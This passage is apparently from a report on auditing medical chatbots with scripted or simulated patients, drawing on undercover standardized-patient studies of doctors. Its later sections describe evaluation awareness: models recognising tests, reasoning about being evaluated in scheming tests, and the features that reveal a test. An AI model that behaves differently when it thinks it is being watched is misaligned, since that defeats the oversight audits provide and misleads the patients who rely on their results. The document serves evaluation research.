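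Every script contained one medical hint and one hint about the patient's life. The patient's answers varied between versions when the doctor followed up on these hints. For example, the asthma patient might or might not have acid reflux, and might or might not be able to afford the inhaler. This gives four versions of each case that sound the same until the doctor asks about the hints.

Testers made about 400 visits to practices in Chicago and Milwaukee, according to Medical Xpress (2010). The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors. The doctors followed up 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the hints about the patient's life. Their plans were free of error in 73% of visits when neither hint turned out to matter, 38% when only the medical hint did, 22% when only the hint about the patient's life did, and 9% when both did. The scripts gave doctors a chance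 to go wrong at every visit, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary practice.

Asking the patient was often not enough to prevent an error. In an earlier study of 54 clinicians, *Defining and Exposing Contextual Errors in Medical Decision Making*, every medical error came from failing to bring out the crucial fact. But in 56% of the contextual errors, the clinician did not use the crucial information in the plan. The team had first tried the cases on 16 other physicians, who agreed on what would count as an error.

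Most of these errors don't show up in medical records, because a doctor who never asks about a patient's job has nothing to write down about it. *Uncharted territory* put the cost of the errors in 399 of the Chicago and Milwaukee visits at about $174,000. A reviewer with only the records could have found errors accounting for $8,745 of that.

Chatbots may have a similar weakness. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to exclude questions models could have trained on, traced 35–48% of leading models' errors to neglecting or failing to integrate the patient's context. Missing knowledge accounted for no more than 8%. "Context" there includes drugs the patient cannot take and other illnesses, so the category is broader than Weiner's. A script that mentions a lost job in passing would be a harder test, because the chatbot would have to notice the hint and ask about it.

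### Adapting the script to a chatbot

A doctor in Patna who hears the classic opening line can see that the patient is a thin man in his thirties and knows that tuberculosis is common in India. A chatbot gets only the line's fourteen words, and the same words from someone in Ohio would more likely describe a lingering chest infection.

A sensible rule is to put in the first message what a doctor would learn by looking, such as age, sex and place, and to hold back whatever a doctor would have to ask. Real users often leave out even the basics, so a second version without them is worth running. Adding detail can mislead a model as well as help it. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested models on 171 questions with three levels of context. Richer context cleared up some uncertainty, mainly about the prescribed procedure, but also led models to make new, unsupported assumptions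 about the patient.

Chatbots also ask questions differently from doctors. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) typed a message about vomiting and possible food poisoning into ChatGPT. It replied with a page of advice and then four numbered questions, asking for eight facts in total. Answering all eight rewards the chatbot for a questionnaire that a sick person might never finish reading, while answering only the first may penalize it for asking several things at once. Answering everything is closer to what testers do in clinics, and a variant in which the tester answers only the first two questions would show how much this choice affects the results.

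If the chatbot doesn't ask any questions, the tester shouldn't volunteer information. The tester can give it another chance to ask with one neutral line, such as "OK, so what should I do?" If it still asks nothing, the conversation can end there.

For questions outside the script, testers need a default answer that fits the biography and adds no medical information, such as "no" or "I'm not sure". This is easier when typing than in a clinic, because the tester can look up what a colleague said last time. New answers should be added to the script during piloting, since adding them halfway through the study would make later trials differ from earlier ones. Chatbots may also ask for a temperature or a photograph. A tester who is typing can report any temperature the script calls for, so cases can include illnesses that a healthy person could not fake in front of a doctor.

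Unlike a doctor, a chatbot won't end the consultation, so researchers need a rule for when the tester stops. The tester can stop after a fixed number of messages, or when the chatbot has made a recommendation and has no more questions. A fixed limit is simpler but puts a chatbot that asks one question at a time at a disadvantage. Combining the two seems best, with the tester normally stopping after the recommendation and a generous message limit in case the conversation runs too long.

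Asking outright for a diagnosis is natural for a patient but can change the result, much as the father's request for ORS did in India. In a Mumbai study, Kwan and colleagues had some testers wait until the end of the visit to say they had heard the tests were free, so the remark could not affect anything the doctor had done before it. The share of testers given a voucher for a free X-ray rose from 20.3% to 28.6%, although the difference was no longer significant once the team allowed for the small number of testers. A chatbot tester can likewise wait for the recommendation before asking "What do you think I have?", and researchers can score the answers before and after the question separately.

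### Advice before questions

Hua and colleagues tested how chatbots respond when a patient's first complaint is vague. They use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between that muddled complaint and a problem that a clinician can act on. Physicians wrote four cases that sound harmless at first. In one, a vomiting patient later mentions a "sugar problem" and a skipped shot, then odd breathing, which together suggest a dangerous complication of diabetes. The other three patients have upper abdominal pain, chest pain, and a sore calf after a long ride.

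On 28 July 2026 the team ran each case once on three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with no added instruction. They then ran each case once more with an instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, correct risky plans, direct the patient to the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician.

| What the model did | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
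| Asked at least three questions bearing on urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Corrected a risky plan once the patient stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The drop from nine to zero mostly shows that the models followed the instruction, which told them not to give home-care steps until they had asked their questions. Early advice is also not always dangerous, and some of the nine replies did ask questions. The chest-pain case changed least because "chest hurt" was alarming enough to prompt questions and emergency warnings without the instruction.

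In these scripts, the patient also breaks the rule of answering only when asked, revealing the next fact on schedule whatever the model does. The team therefore ran the vomiting and calf cases again with a patient simulator that answered only the questions put to it. The long car ride came out in all six calf conversations. The diabetes, which was the most important thing to ask about, came out before its scripted disclosure in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. However, the models may have run out of turns, because the instruction also called for a few questions at a time and each conversation lasted only four patient messages.

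The study's 12 results per condition come from four cases, each run once on three models. That is too few to show how often chatbots behave this way or which model is best. The team scored the transcripts without blinding and did not compare the chatbots with doctors. With no harmless cases, the study also cannot show whether the instruction would make a chatbot ask everyone with a pulled muscle about blood clots.

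### Scripts that models may have read

A village doctor is unlikely to have read the paper that contains the test, but a language model may well have trained on it. The classic tuberculosis opening line appears in open-access articles, sometimes in a table beside the correct management. *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*, a study in Pakistan, prints a nearly identical one. *The Quality of Tuberculosis Care in Urban Migrant Clinics in China* refers readers to the full script in Mandarin and English. In *Using Standardized Patients to Measure Health Care Quality*, Kwan, Bergkvist and colleagues offer training material and questionnaires online for anyone to reuse. Hua's scripts and transcripts are also public.

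Publishing scripts is good practice in research on doctors because it lets other teams repeat the study. But when a chatbot answers a published case correctly, it may have inferred that the patient needs a sputum test, or it may have matched a familiar sentence to the answer printed next to it.

Fresh variants of a published case help to separate memory from skill. The simplest kind keeps the medical facts and changes everything else, including the wording, the patient's job and family, and the order in which the patient mentions the symptoms. If a chatbot does much better on the published wording than on several new versions of equal difficulty, memory is a likely reason. A second kind changes a fact that matters. Suppose the cough has lasted three days instead of three weeks, and everyone at home has a cold. Correct management is now rest and advice on when to seek help, and a chatbot that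 still urges a tuberculosis test is probably matching the pattern of the original case.

Experts must review each new version of a case, since changing the patient's job or town can alter how likely the disease is. Results on a new case also can't be compared directly with the thousands of visits in which doctors saw the old one. Researchers can keep the comparison by running the published case alongside the new ones and withholding the new scripts until the trials end.

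## Who plays the patient: trained people, the public or a language model

In clinics, only trained testers can play the patient, because a doctor would soon notice an amateur. A chatbot receives only typed words, so researchers can also give the script to untrained members of the public or to a language model.

Who plays the patient changes what the test measures. A trained tester answers the chatbot's questions accurately, so a bad result is probably the chatbot's fault. Members of the public leave things out and ignore good advice, so their results depend on both the person and the chatbot. A language model can produce thousands of conversations quickly, but these are useful only if the chatbot responds to the simulated patient much as it would to a person.

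| Who plays the patient | Realism | Consistency | Cost and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tester | Believable, but clearer about symptoms than many patients | High, after training and practice | Weeks of training; hundreds or a few thousand conversations |
| Member of the public | Ordinary wording, omissions and misunderstandings, but no real illness or fear | Low, which is partly the point | About £1.20 per case in participants' pay in one large experiment |
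| Patient simulator | Fluent, but often too polite and cooperative | Same instructions every time, but it may invent symptoms | Little extra cost per conversation; people still have to check samples |

Real patients would be more realistic than any of these, but then researchers usually don't know the right answer. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a trial in which 13,917 Fitbit users discussed their symptoms with one of five versions of a chatbot. Only 1,228 of them reported a diagnosis from a clinician, so for the other nine in ten there was no clinician's diagnosis to compare with the chatbot's. The trial still found that versions that interviewed users about their symptoms before offering a diagnosis did substantially better than those that let users lead the conversation.

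### Members of the public with a scenario

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults through an online panel and paid them £2.25 each. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, which could mean bleeding around the brain. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to mention.

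The team randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. They chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming one relevant condition counted as correct.

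The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same two questions directly. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

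| Model | Right level of care, given the full scenario | Relevant condition, given the full scenario | Relevant condition mentioned to the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The team collected these responses between August and October 2024, and the companies have since replaced all three models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. The newer models that Hua and colleagues tested usually asked about urgency in their first reply, which suggests that newer models may also ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using them will also do better.

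### Where the conversations broke down

Participants often told the model too little. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 opening messages contained only part of the necessary information. The participant added symptoms later in seven of those 16 conversations. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

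Participants also often failed to use the models' suggestions. The models' replies included a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but only about a third of participants' final answers did. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than choosing from the suggestions at random.

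Two participants with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had said that the headache came on suddenly. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* lists such sensitivity to small differences in wording among the study's three main problems, but sudden onset is an important clue to bleeding around the brain, and GPT-4o should have asked the second participant about it. The advice to lie down was bad in any case, since the same symptoms can mean meningitis.

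Trained testers would expose only some of these failures. If they reveal the sudden onset only when asked, they would catch a chatbot that doesn't ask. But they would not show that a user overlooks the right answer in a list of three, because an audit scores what the chatbot recommends. An audit result would therefore be closer to the 66% to 73% of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition than to the 34.5%.

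Members of the public playing patients may also behave differently from real ones. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) points out that online participants acting out a scenario have less at stake and may react less emotionally. Someone with gallstones can feel where it hurts, while a participant has to remember it from the scenario and so may leave out details that a patient would mention. But real patients may leave things out too, because they may be frightened or embarrassed and have no written summary to copy from. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

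### Replacing the participants with a simulator

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. They told it that it had no medical knowledge and instructed it to use lay terms, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It held ten conversations for each scenario with each of the three models, 300 in all, and answered the same two questions at the end.

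The simulated participants did much better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right level of care in 57.3%. That alone would not make the simulator useless. If it had been too optimistic by the same amount in every scenario, researchers could have corrected for it. To check, the team fitted a line across the ten scenarios for each model:

Human accuracy = a + b × simulated accuracy

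If b is 1, people score 10 points higher on scenarios where simulated participants score 10 points higher. If b is 0, the simulated score does not help predict the human one. For the level of care, b was 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For conditions, it was −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios. The Command R+ estimate for conditions has a margin of error of ±0.51, so some relationship could exist. But nobody could have used this simulator to predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

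The simulated participants also varied too little to stand in for a group of different people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

The experiment tested one simulator with a short prompt, so it doesn't show that every simulator would fail this way. Medical exam questions were no better as a substitute for human users. The team scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios.

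### How researchers build a patient simulator

*PersonaChatBench* (2026) divides each medical case into an opening message, a private list of facts for the simulator that plays the patient, and material that only the graders see. That material includes the diagnosis, unless the patient would already know it. Each of the 200 cases runs with five personas and one neutral patient, for 1,200 conversations per chatbot. The personas differ in traits such as trust, patience and willingness to volunteer information, while the medical facts stay the same.

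Developers draw simulated patients' facts and personas from different sources. *PatientSim* (2025) takes its cases from hospital records and defines 37 types of patient by their personality, language proficiency, recall of their medical history and level of confusion. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) adds vagueness about symptoms. *SIM-UT* (2026) bases its personas for chatbots in India and South Africa on conversations with actual users. Some of its Indian patients mix Hindi and English, and local experts reviewed the simulated conversations until they judged them representative.

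A simulator must also stick to the facts, which becomes harder when its instructions tell it to be forgetful or confused. Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, use a second step to check each reply before the chatbot receives it:

1. A language model writes the patient's reply from the medical record, without the diagnosis, and from instructions such as "poor memory, level 3".
2. The same language model, now acting as a checker, splits the reply into separate medical claims and compares them with the record and a large medical dictionary. "I take my blood pressure pill" passes if the patient takes such a drug. "I take my diabetes pill" fails if the patient has no diabetes.
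3. If a claim fails, the model rewrites the reply, up to twice.

Without the check, the simulator invented symptoms in 24.2% of responses. A simpler check that relied on a prompt reduced the rate to 17.8%, and the full check reduced it to 6.7%. Even 6.7% is high for a method that depends on knowing the patient's illness, because one invented symptom can change what counts as correct management.

Mansouri and colleagues used the simulator to measure how much difficult patients reduce accuracy. They ran 300 cases on seven models that anyone can download, first with clear patients and then with patients who had two of six difficulties: poor memory, limited health literacy, strong emotion, rambling, reluctance to share embarrassing facts, and fixed beliefs from reading online. The most accurate model's share of correct diagnoses fell from 84.5% to 69.2%, and the least accurate model's from 58.0%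 to 33.5%. Conversations became 34% to 55% longer.

These drops depend on how difficult the researchers made the patients. A single difficulty lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, and real patients may have several of the six difficulties or none. The experiment is good evidence that clear patients make a test easier, but the drop of 15 to 25 points is not an estimate of how much accuracy a chatbot loses with the public.

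### Does the simulator sound like a patient?

Simulated patients can be called realistic because they sound real to a clinician or because the chatbot asks them the same questions and gives them the same advice as real patients. A simulated patient who says "um" and complains about the weather, but mentions every important symptom, would sound convincing and still make the test too easy. The test might still give accurate results if the patient sounds stilted but leaves out the same facts that real patients do.

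Many researchers check only how the simulator sounds. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play 44 patients with breathing problems. They gave it a structured summary of each case and told it to start with the main complaint and mention other symptoms only when asked or when relevant. Two experts read 21 conversations and judged 96.6% of its replies accurate and appropriate. Fifty psychology students then read 20 dialogues, half with human patients and half with GPT-4o, and guessed which patients were human.

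The students could tell human dialogues from simulated ones to some extent, since they called 81.2% of the human dialogues human but only 58% of the simulated ones. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues conclude that the simulator passed the Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a person, because the students correctly identified only 42% of the simulated dialogues, which is worse than guessing. That conclusion is too strong because the students tended to answer "human" whatever they read, which lowered their score on simulated dialogues and raised it on human ones. Half the students got a hint that computers write more formally and avoid filler words, and they identified 51.7% of the simulated patients, compared with 32.2% for the rest.

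The human patients in this test were resident doctors acting for a research dataset, and the judges were not clinicians. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) also compares simulators with acted dialogue, and explains that privacy rules often prevent the use of real consultations. GPT-4o also answered questions from the original transcripts, so its answers could not change what the doctor asked next. An instruction to make up anything missing from the case summary would cause problems in an audit too, because the patient might smoke in one trial and not in the next. Writing a default answer into the script avoids this.

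Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, had a better standard of comparison in 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot. They found that patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. Their simulator separately controls the medical facts, the patient's emotional state, the patient's strategy in the conversation and the writing style. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the team work at Verily, which has its own health chatbot.

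A simulated patient can sound realistic without sticking to the facts. In the VeriSim experiment, a physician and a nurse rated the full system's realism at 4.05 out of 5. They gave 4.18 to the version without any checks, which invented symptoms more than three times as often.

### Does the chatbot respond as it would to a real patient?

Matos and colleagues also tested whether a patient's manner affects the advice. They ran four language models on 1,164 cases that clinicians had graded for urgency, using five types of patient. Communication style could significantly change the triage result. If a simulator's style is unrealistic, the measured error rate can therefore be wrong even when every medical fact is right. To know whether a simulated anxious patient leads a chatbot to make the same mistakes as a real one does, researchers have to compare the two on the same cases.

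Comparisons outside medicine suggest that simulated users usually make the assistant's task too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 tasks with an AI assistant. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and rarely showed realistic frustration, so the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) similarly found that simulated patients gave more polite and orderly answers than real patients.

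The error can go in either direction. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made AI assistants look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better than they were on moderate ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every simulated score would not correct it. Training the simulator on real users' messages may help more. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Naous and colleagues in which assistants appeared to perform substantially worse with simulators trained this way, which exposed weaknesses that more cooperative simulators had hidden.

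Simulators can still be useful without predicting exact scores. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), researchers trained a model to interview simulated psychiatric patients, then had clinicians play the patients. The clinicians gave the trained model 3.39 for empathy and the original model 2.89, and independent psychiatrists rated the trained model's diagnostic reasoning higher. The training therefore carried over from simulated patients to people, but clinicians are probably cooperative and articulate patients too, so this is weaker evidence about how the model would do with the public.

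For an audit, the safest use of a simulator is to try out scripts and look for cases that might go wrong. Before reporting error rates from simulated conversations, researchers should run a sample of the same cases with trained testers and members of the public, and check that the chatbot fails on the same ones. Comparing overall error rates is not enough, because the chatbot could fail equally often with simulated and human patients but on different cases.

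Das and colleagues argue that undercover testers don't need to imitate real patients, but this only partly helps in choosing who should play the patient. Testers in a clinic still have to be believable. With a chatbot, which facts the tester leaves out may matter more than believability, unless the model detects that the user is simulated and changes its behaviour.

### Announced patient actors in Google's studies

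Google has tested its medical chatbots with people who play patients openly. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) tested AI co-clinician, a system that talks to patients over video, with ten resident doctors in internal medicine playing the patients. The team chose doctors because the actors had to imitate physical signs, including some that they should show only if the system asked for the right movement. The scripts for the 20 cases also listed facts that the actor should reveal only when asked.

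The actors performed each case four times in random order, for AI co-clinician, a simpler version of it, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and one of three primary care doctors. A second actor repeated ten of the cases in the same way, which brought the total to 120 consultations. The actors didn't know which AI system they were talking to, but they knew when they were talking to a doctor. The doctors didn't know the diagnosis but knew that the researchers were comparing them with AI.

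AI co-clinician and the doctors both scored 92% on triage. The doctors did better at checking for warning signs (87% against 67%) and at physical examination (73% against 51%). Shah and colleagues note that AI systems had matched or beaten doctors in earlier studies that used text chat. Video adds a difficulty that typed scripts don't have, because the system may misidentify the part of the abdomen the patient is pointing to.

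The actors also scored the consultations, a job that undercover testers mostly leave to researchers. When two actors had played the same case, they ranked the doctors, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime in nearly the same order on the total score for case-specific items (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). They hardly agreed on how clearly each had explained things (0.14), and didn't agree at all on how well each had dealt with the patient's concerns (−0.06).

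The biggest difference from an undercover visit is that the doctors knew they were being tested. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the doctors perform better than usual, and cite studies in which unannounced standardized patients found worse care. AI co-clinician might therefore compare better with doctors in ordinary practice than it did in this study. It is hard to guess how much better, because the know-do gap was very large among private providers in Delhi and absent among the American physicians whom Peabody tested. The three doctors in Google's study worked at two academic medical centres, so they may be more like Peabody's physicians.

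In the AI consultations, the actors used a research system through a research website, whereas an undercover tester would use the same product as the public. The actors were also unusually good patients, who followed the physical examination instructions precisely and probably used medical vocabulary. No case involved a harmless symptom that would go away on its own, so the study can't show whether the system sends healthy people to hospital.

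The actors also had no reason to fear the answers. Shah and colleagues report that in a clinical trial of AMIE, an earlier Google system, real patients rated the chatbot's empathy considerably lower than patient actors had.

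## Keeping the doctor or the chatbot unaware of the test

Unlike Google's video study, an undercover test works only if the doctor believes the tester is a real patient. How much detection affects the results depends on how often doctors notice the test and how much they change their behavior when they do. Researchers have measured both in clinics. For chatbots, they have better measurements of whether models can recognize a test than of whether recognizing one changes their advice.

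### How much being watched changes care

In Tanzania, researchers measured the quality of consultations by interviewing patients as they left clinics, before and after an observer began sitting in. According to Aujla and colleagues, quality started at just over 50%, rose by 13 percentage points when the observation began, and fell back to its old level after 10 to 15 observed consultations. The researchers used patient interviews throughout, so a change of method cannot explain the rise.

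A study in Benin compared observed consultations for sick children with undercover visits. The median quality indicator was 16.4 points higher under observation, but the differences ranged from 1.7 points lower to 61.1 points higher. The observed children were real patients with their own illnesses, so differences between the cases may explain part of the gap.

Ethiopian health workers showed no sign of treating children better when observed. In *Assessing the Quality of Sick Child Care Provided by Community Health Workers*, Miller, Amouzou and colleagues (2015) compared register entries for 246 children treated in front of the survey team with entries for 298 children treated earlier. According to the registers, health workers managed 66% of the first group correctly and 68% of the second. However, Aujla and colleagues note that the registers often listed steps that health workers had skipped,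 which could hide a real difference.

*Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* compared two announced tests of 20 practitioners in Myanmar. Each practitioner treated a real child with a fever, then a life-size doll whose "mother" was an actor. Their scores on the two tests agreed by more than 90% in every area except questions about earlier malaria medicines. But an observer was in the room both times, so the agreement doesn't show what practitioners do when no one is observing them.

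### How often doctors notice

To measure detection, researchers usually contact the providers after the visits, ask whether any patient seemed fake, and compare the description of that patient's age, sex and symptoms with the actual testers. Wiseman and colleagues report that in most studies in poorer countries, providers correctly identify 5% of testers or fewer. Grand Challenges Canada, which funded the Delhi tuberculosis pilot, reports a rate of 4.7% in that study. In *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009) found three reports from richer countries with rates of about 3%.

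The description matters because doctors sometimes mistake real patients for standardized patients. Aujla and colleagues report false alarm rates of 1% to 6% in recent studies. A doctor who claims to have spotted a standardized patient may have seen a real patient with an odd manner.

Some teams had much less success keeping doctors unaware of the test. In one study, family medicine residents noticed the tester in 45 of 104 visits, often because the tester came from a different social class than the clinic's usual patients or did not behave like the heavy drinker in the script. The residents' checklist scores were substantially higher when they noticed the tester. In *Fielding incognito standardised patients as 'known' patients in a controlled trial*, the testers posed as existing patients of the practice, with false medical details planted in its files. Trainee doctors detected them in 74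 of 287 visits, and flaws in the planted records were one of the main reasons.

The highest detection rate comes from California. *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice* (Luck and Peabody, 2002) reports that physicians detected the tester in 27 of 40 recorded visits, and attributes this to their having agreed to take part. That can't be the whole explanation, since the providers in the Delhi pilot had also consented.

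Scheduling helps keep detection low. In Mumbai and Patna, Kwan and colleagues sent no provider more than two testers within five days, and sent the classic tuberculosis case before the more obvious ones.

The detection rate also depends on how researchers measure it. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a study of online doctors in China, counted detection as zero because no doctor voiced a suspicion. This is weaker evidence than a survey, because a doctor with doubts may have finished the consultation without mentioning them. But surveys can overstate detection, since a doctor who has just learned that a tester came may claim to have known all along.

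If researchers keep the detected visits in their results, a rough calculation shows how much the average suffers:

Error = share of visits detected × change in care when the doctor notices

Suppose doctors give care that scores 13 points higher when they notice a tester, as they did when they were observed in Tanzania. If they detected 5% of testers, average care would look 0.65 points better than it is, which is too little to matter in most studies. If they detected 43%, as family medicine residents did, the error would be 5.6 points.

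### Checking what testers remember

An actor can fool the doctor and still report the visit inaccurately. To check the actors' reports, Luck and Peabody hid a digital pen recorder on each actor and obtained one usable recording from each of 40 actors. A medical records specialist scored the transcripts with the same checklist the actors had filled in after their visits. The actors and the specialist agreed on 91% of 1,258 items.

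The actors' errors tended to favour the doctors. Judged against the recordings, actors ticked 95% of the things the doctor had done but left blank only 85% of the things the doctor had not done, probably because Luck and Peabody had told them to give the doctor the benefit of the doubt. Another 287 items from the physical examination could not be confirmed from sound alone.

Where hidden recording is unacceptable, Wiseman and colleagues suggest sending a second fieldworker posing as a relative and having both fieldworkers fill in the questionnaire separately.

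### Can a model tell a test from real use?

Just as a doctor may detect a standardized patient, a chatbot may recognize that a conversation is a test, which is called evaluation awareness. In an early example that Anthropic reported in 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked during a search task that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to check whether it was paying attention.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models recognize tests. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and showed each one to a model. They then asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the user seemed to be a real person with an actual problem. Each transcript's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test:

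P(eval) = number of "test" answers ÷ number of questions

The team summarized the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. All three companies have released newer models since, so current models may score higher.

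Li and colleagues describe these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The models also read whole conversations, whereas a chatbot has to write its first reply after a single message. The test transcripts consist largely of short questions and answers, while the real conversations include a larger share of coding sessions, so a model could score well partly by recognizing the type of task.

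Li and colleagues set out to improve an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

Other researchers examine a model's internal activity instead of asking it questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses this activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 on all six models studied. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also found an internal distinction between tests and real use, although nobody had trained the models to make one.

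This work has no direct evidence about health conversations, and Li and colleagues report no separate result for them. A scripted patient with a cough is probably harder to recognize as a test than a benchmark question, because thousands of real people type much the same thing, but this is conjecture.

### Does recognizing a test change the answer?

Models sometimes mention in their output that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs designed to catch a model scheming against its developers. The absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model is unaware of a test, because models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of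 the time, and some may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Several teams, including Anthropic's, found the patterns of internal activity that go with evaluation awareness in models. When they strengthened or suppressed these patterns, the models' behaviour in safety tests changed. This is the best evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. It is stronger than a correlation between remarks about tests and good conduct because the researchers intervened on the pattern itself.

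That evidence still comes from safety tests, in which the approved behaviour is often obvious. A model that recognizes a test of honesty can pass by being honest, but in a triage test it still has to work out how urgent the case is. Recognizing the test might make it more cautious, lead it to name a rare disease as if answering an exam question, or change nothing. Li and colleagues point out that the effect can go either way in general, since a model may also behave badly if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

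Researchers could measure the effect in health conversations with a small experiment. They would run each script twice, once as written and once with a sentence telling the chatbot that the conversation is a test. If the recommendations do not differ, evaluation awareness is unlikely to distort the audit much. If they do, the size of the distortion depends on more than the detection rate, because the model will also mistake some real patients for testers:

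Error = (share of trials recognized − share of real conversations mistaken for tests) × change in behaviour

For example, suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of test conversations, mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, and gives correct advice 10 percentage points more often when it classifies a conversation as a test. The audit would then overstate its accuracy with real patients by 6 points. These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure each of them. They could estimate the first two by showing the model finished transcripts from the audit and from consenting real patients and asking which were tests, much as clinic researchers survey doctors afterwards. They should ask in a separate session so that the question can't affect the advice.

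The Tanzanian clinicians got used to being observed, and their extra effort faded within a day or so of consultations. A chatbot without memory starts every conversation from scratch, so a similar effect would not wear off with more trials.

### What might give a chatbot test away

| Feature | Evidence that it marks a test | What an audit can do |
|---|---|---|
| Exam formatting, such as lettered options | Models rate benchmark transcripts as very likely tests, but Li and colleagues did not isolate the formatting | Write ordinary sentences |
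| Tidy clinical prose | Indirect; the style of the chatbot's replies affects the ratings, but the effect of the patient's style is a conjecture | Base the wording on real patients' messages |
| Forced answers, such as "reply with one word" | Conjecture | Let the chatbot answer freely and classify the answer later |
| Empty account history | Conjecture, though flawed records exposed human testers | Give some accounts an ordinary history |

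Li and colleagues had six models rate how closely real conversations with each of the six resembled real use. Every model gave the highest ratings to conversations with Claude Opus 4.5. Differences between the models that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings, and the researchers attributed most of that to writing style rather than to what users had asked for. A chatbot's replies can therefore make a conversation look more or less like a test, and the auditor can't control them.

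None of the four features proves that a conversation is a test. Some real patients paste in a hospital letter or demand a yes or no, and every account is empty on its first day. Removing forced answers is worthwhile whether or not the model recognizes a test, because they can also change its advice directly.

### Testing the product that patients use

Many researchers access a chatbot's model through its developer interface, which lets a program send text to the model and collect the reply. This is convenient because they can usually choose a particular version of the model and run thousands of trials overnight. But a patient who opens an app uses a system built around that model, and the other parts of that system can change the advice.

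The company's hidden instructions are probably the most important of these parts. They come before the patient's first message, and the company may use them to tell the model to keep answers short, ask questions or recommend seeing a doctor. An added instruction stopped the models Hua and colleagues tested from giving home-care advice too early, so a company's instructions could matter a great deal. An audit through the developer interface leaves out the company's instructions or replaces them with the researcher's guess.

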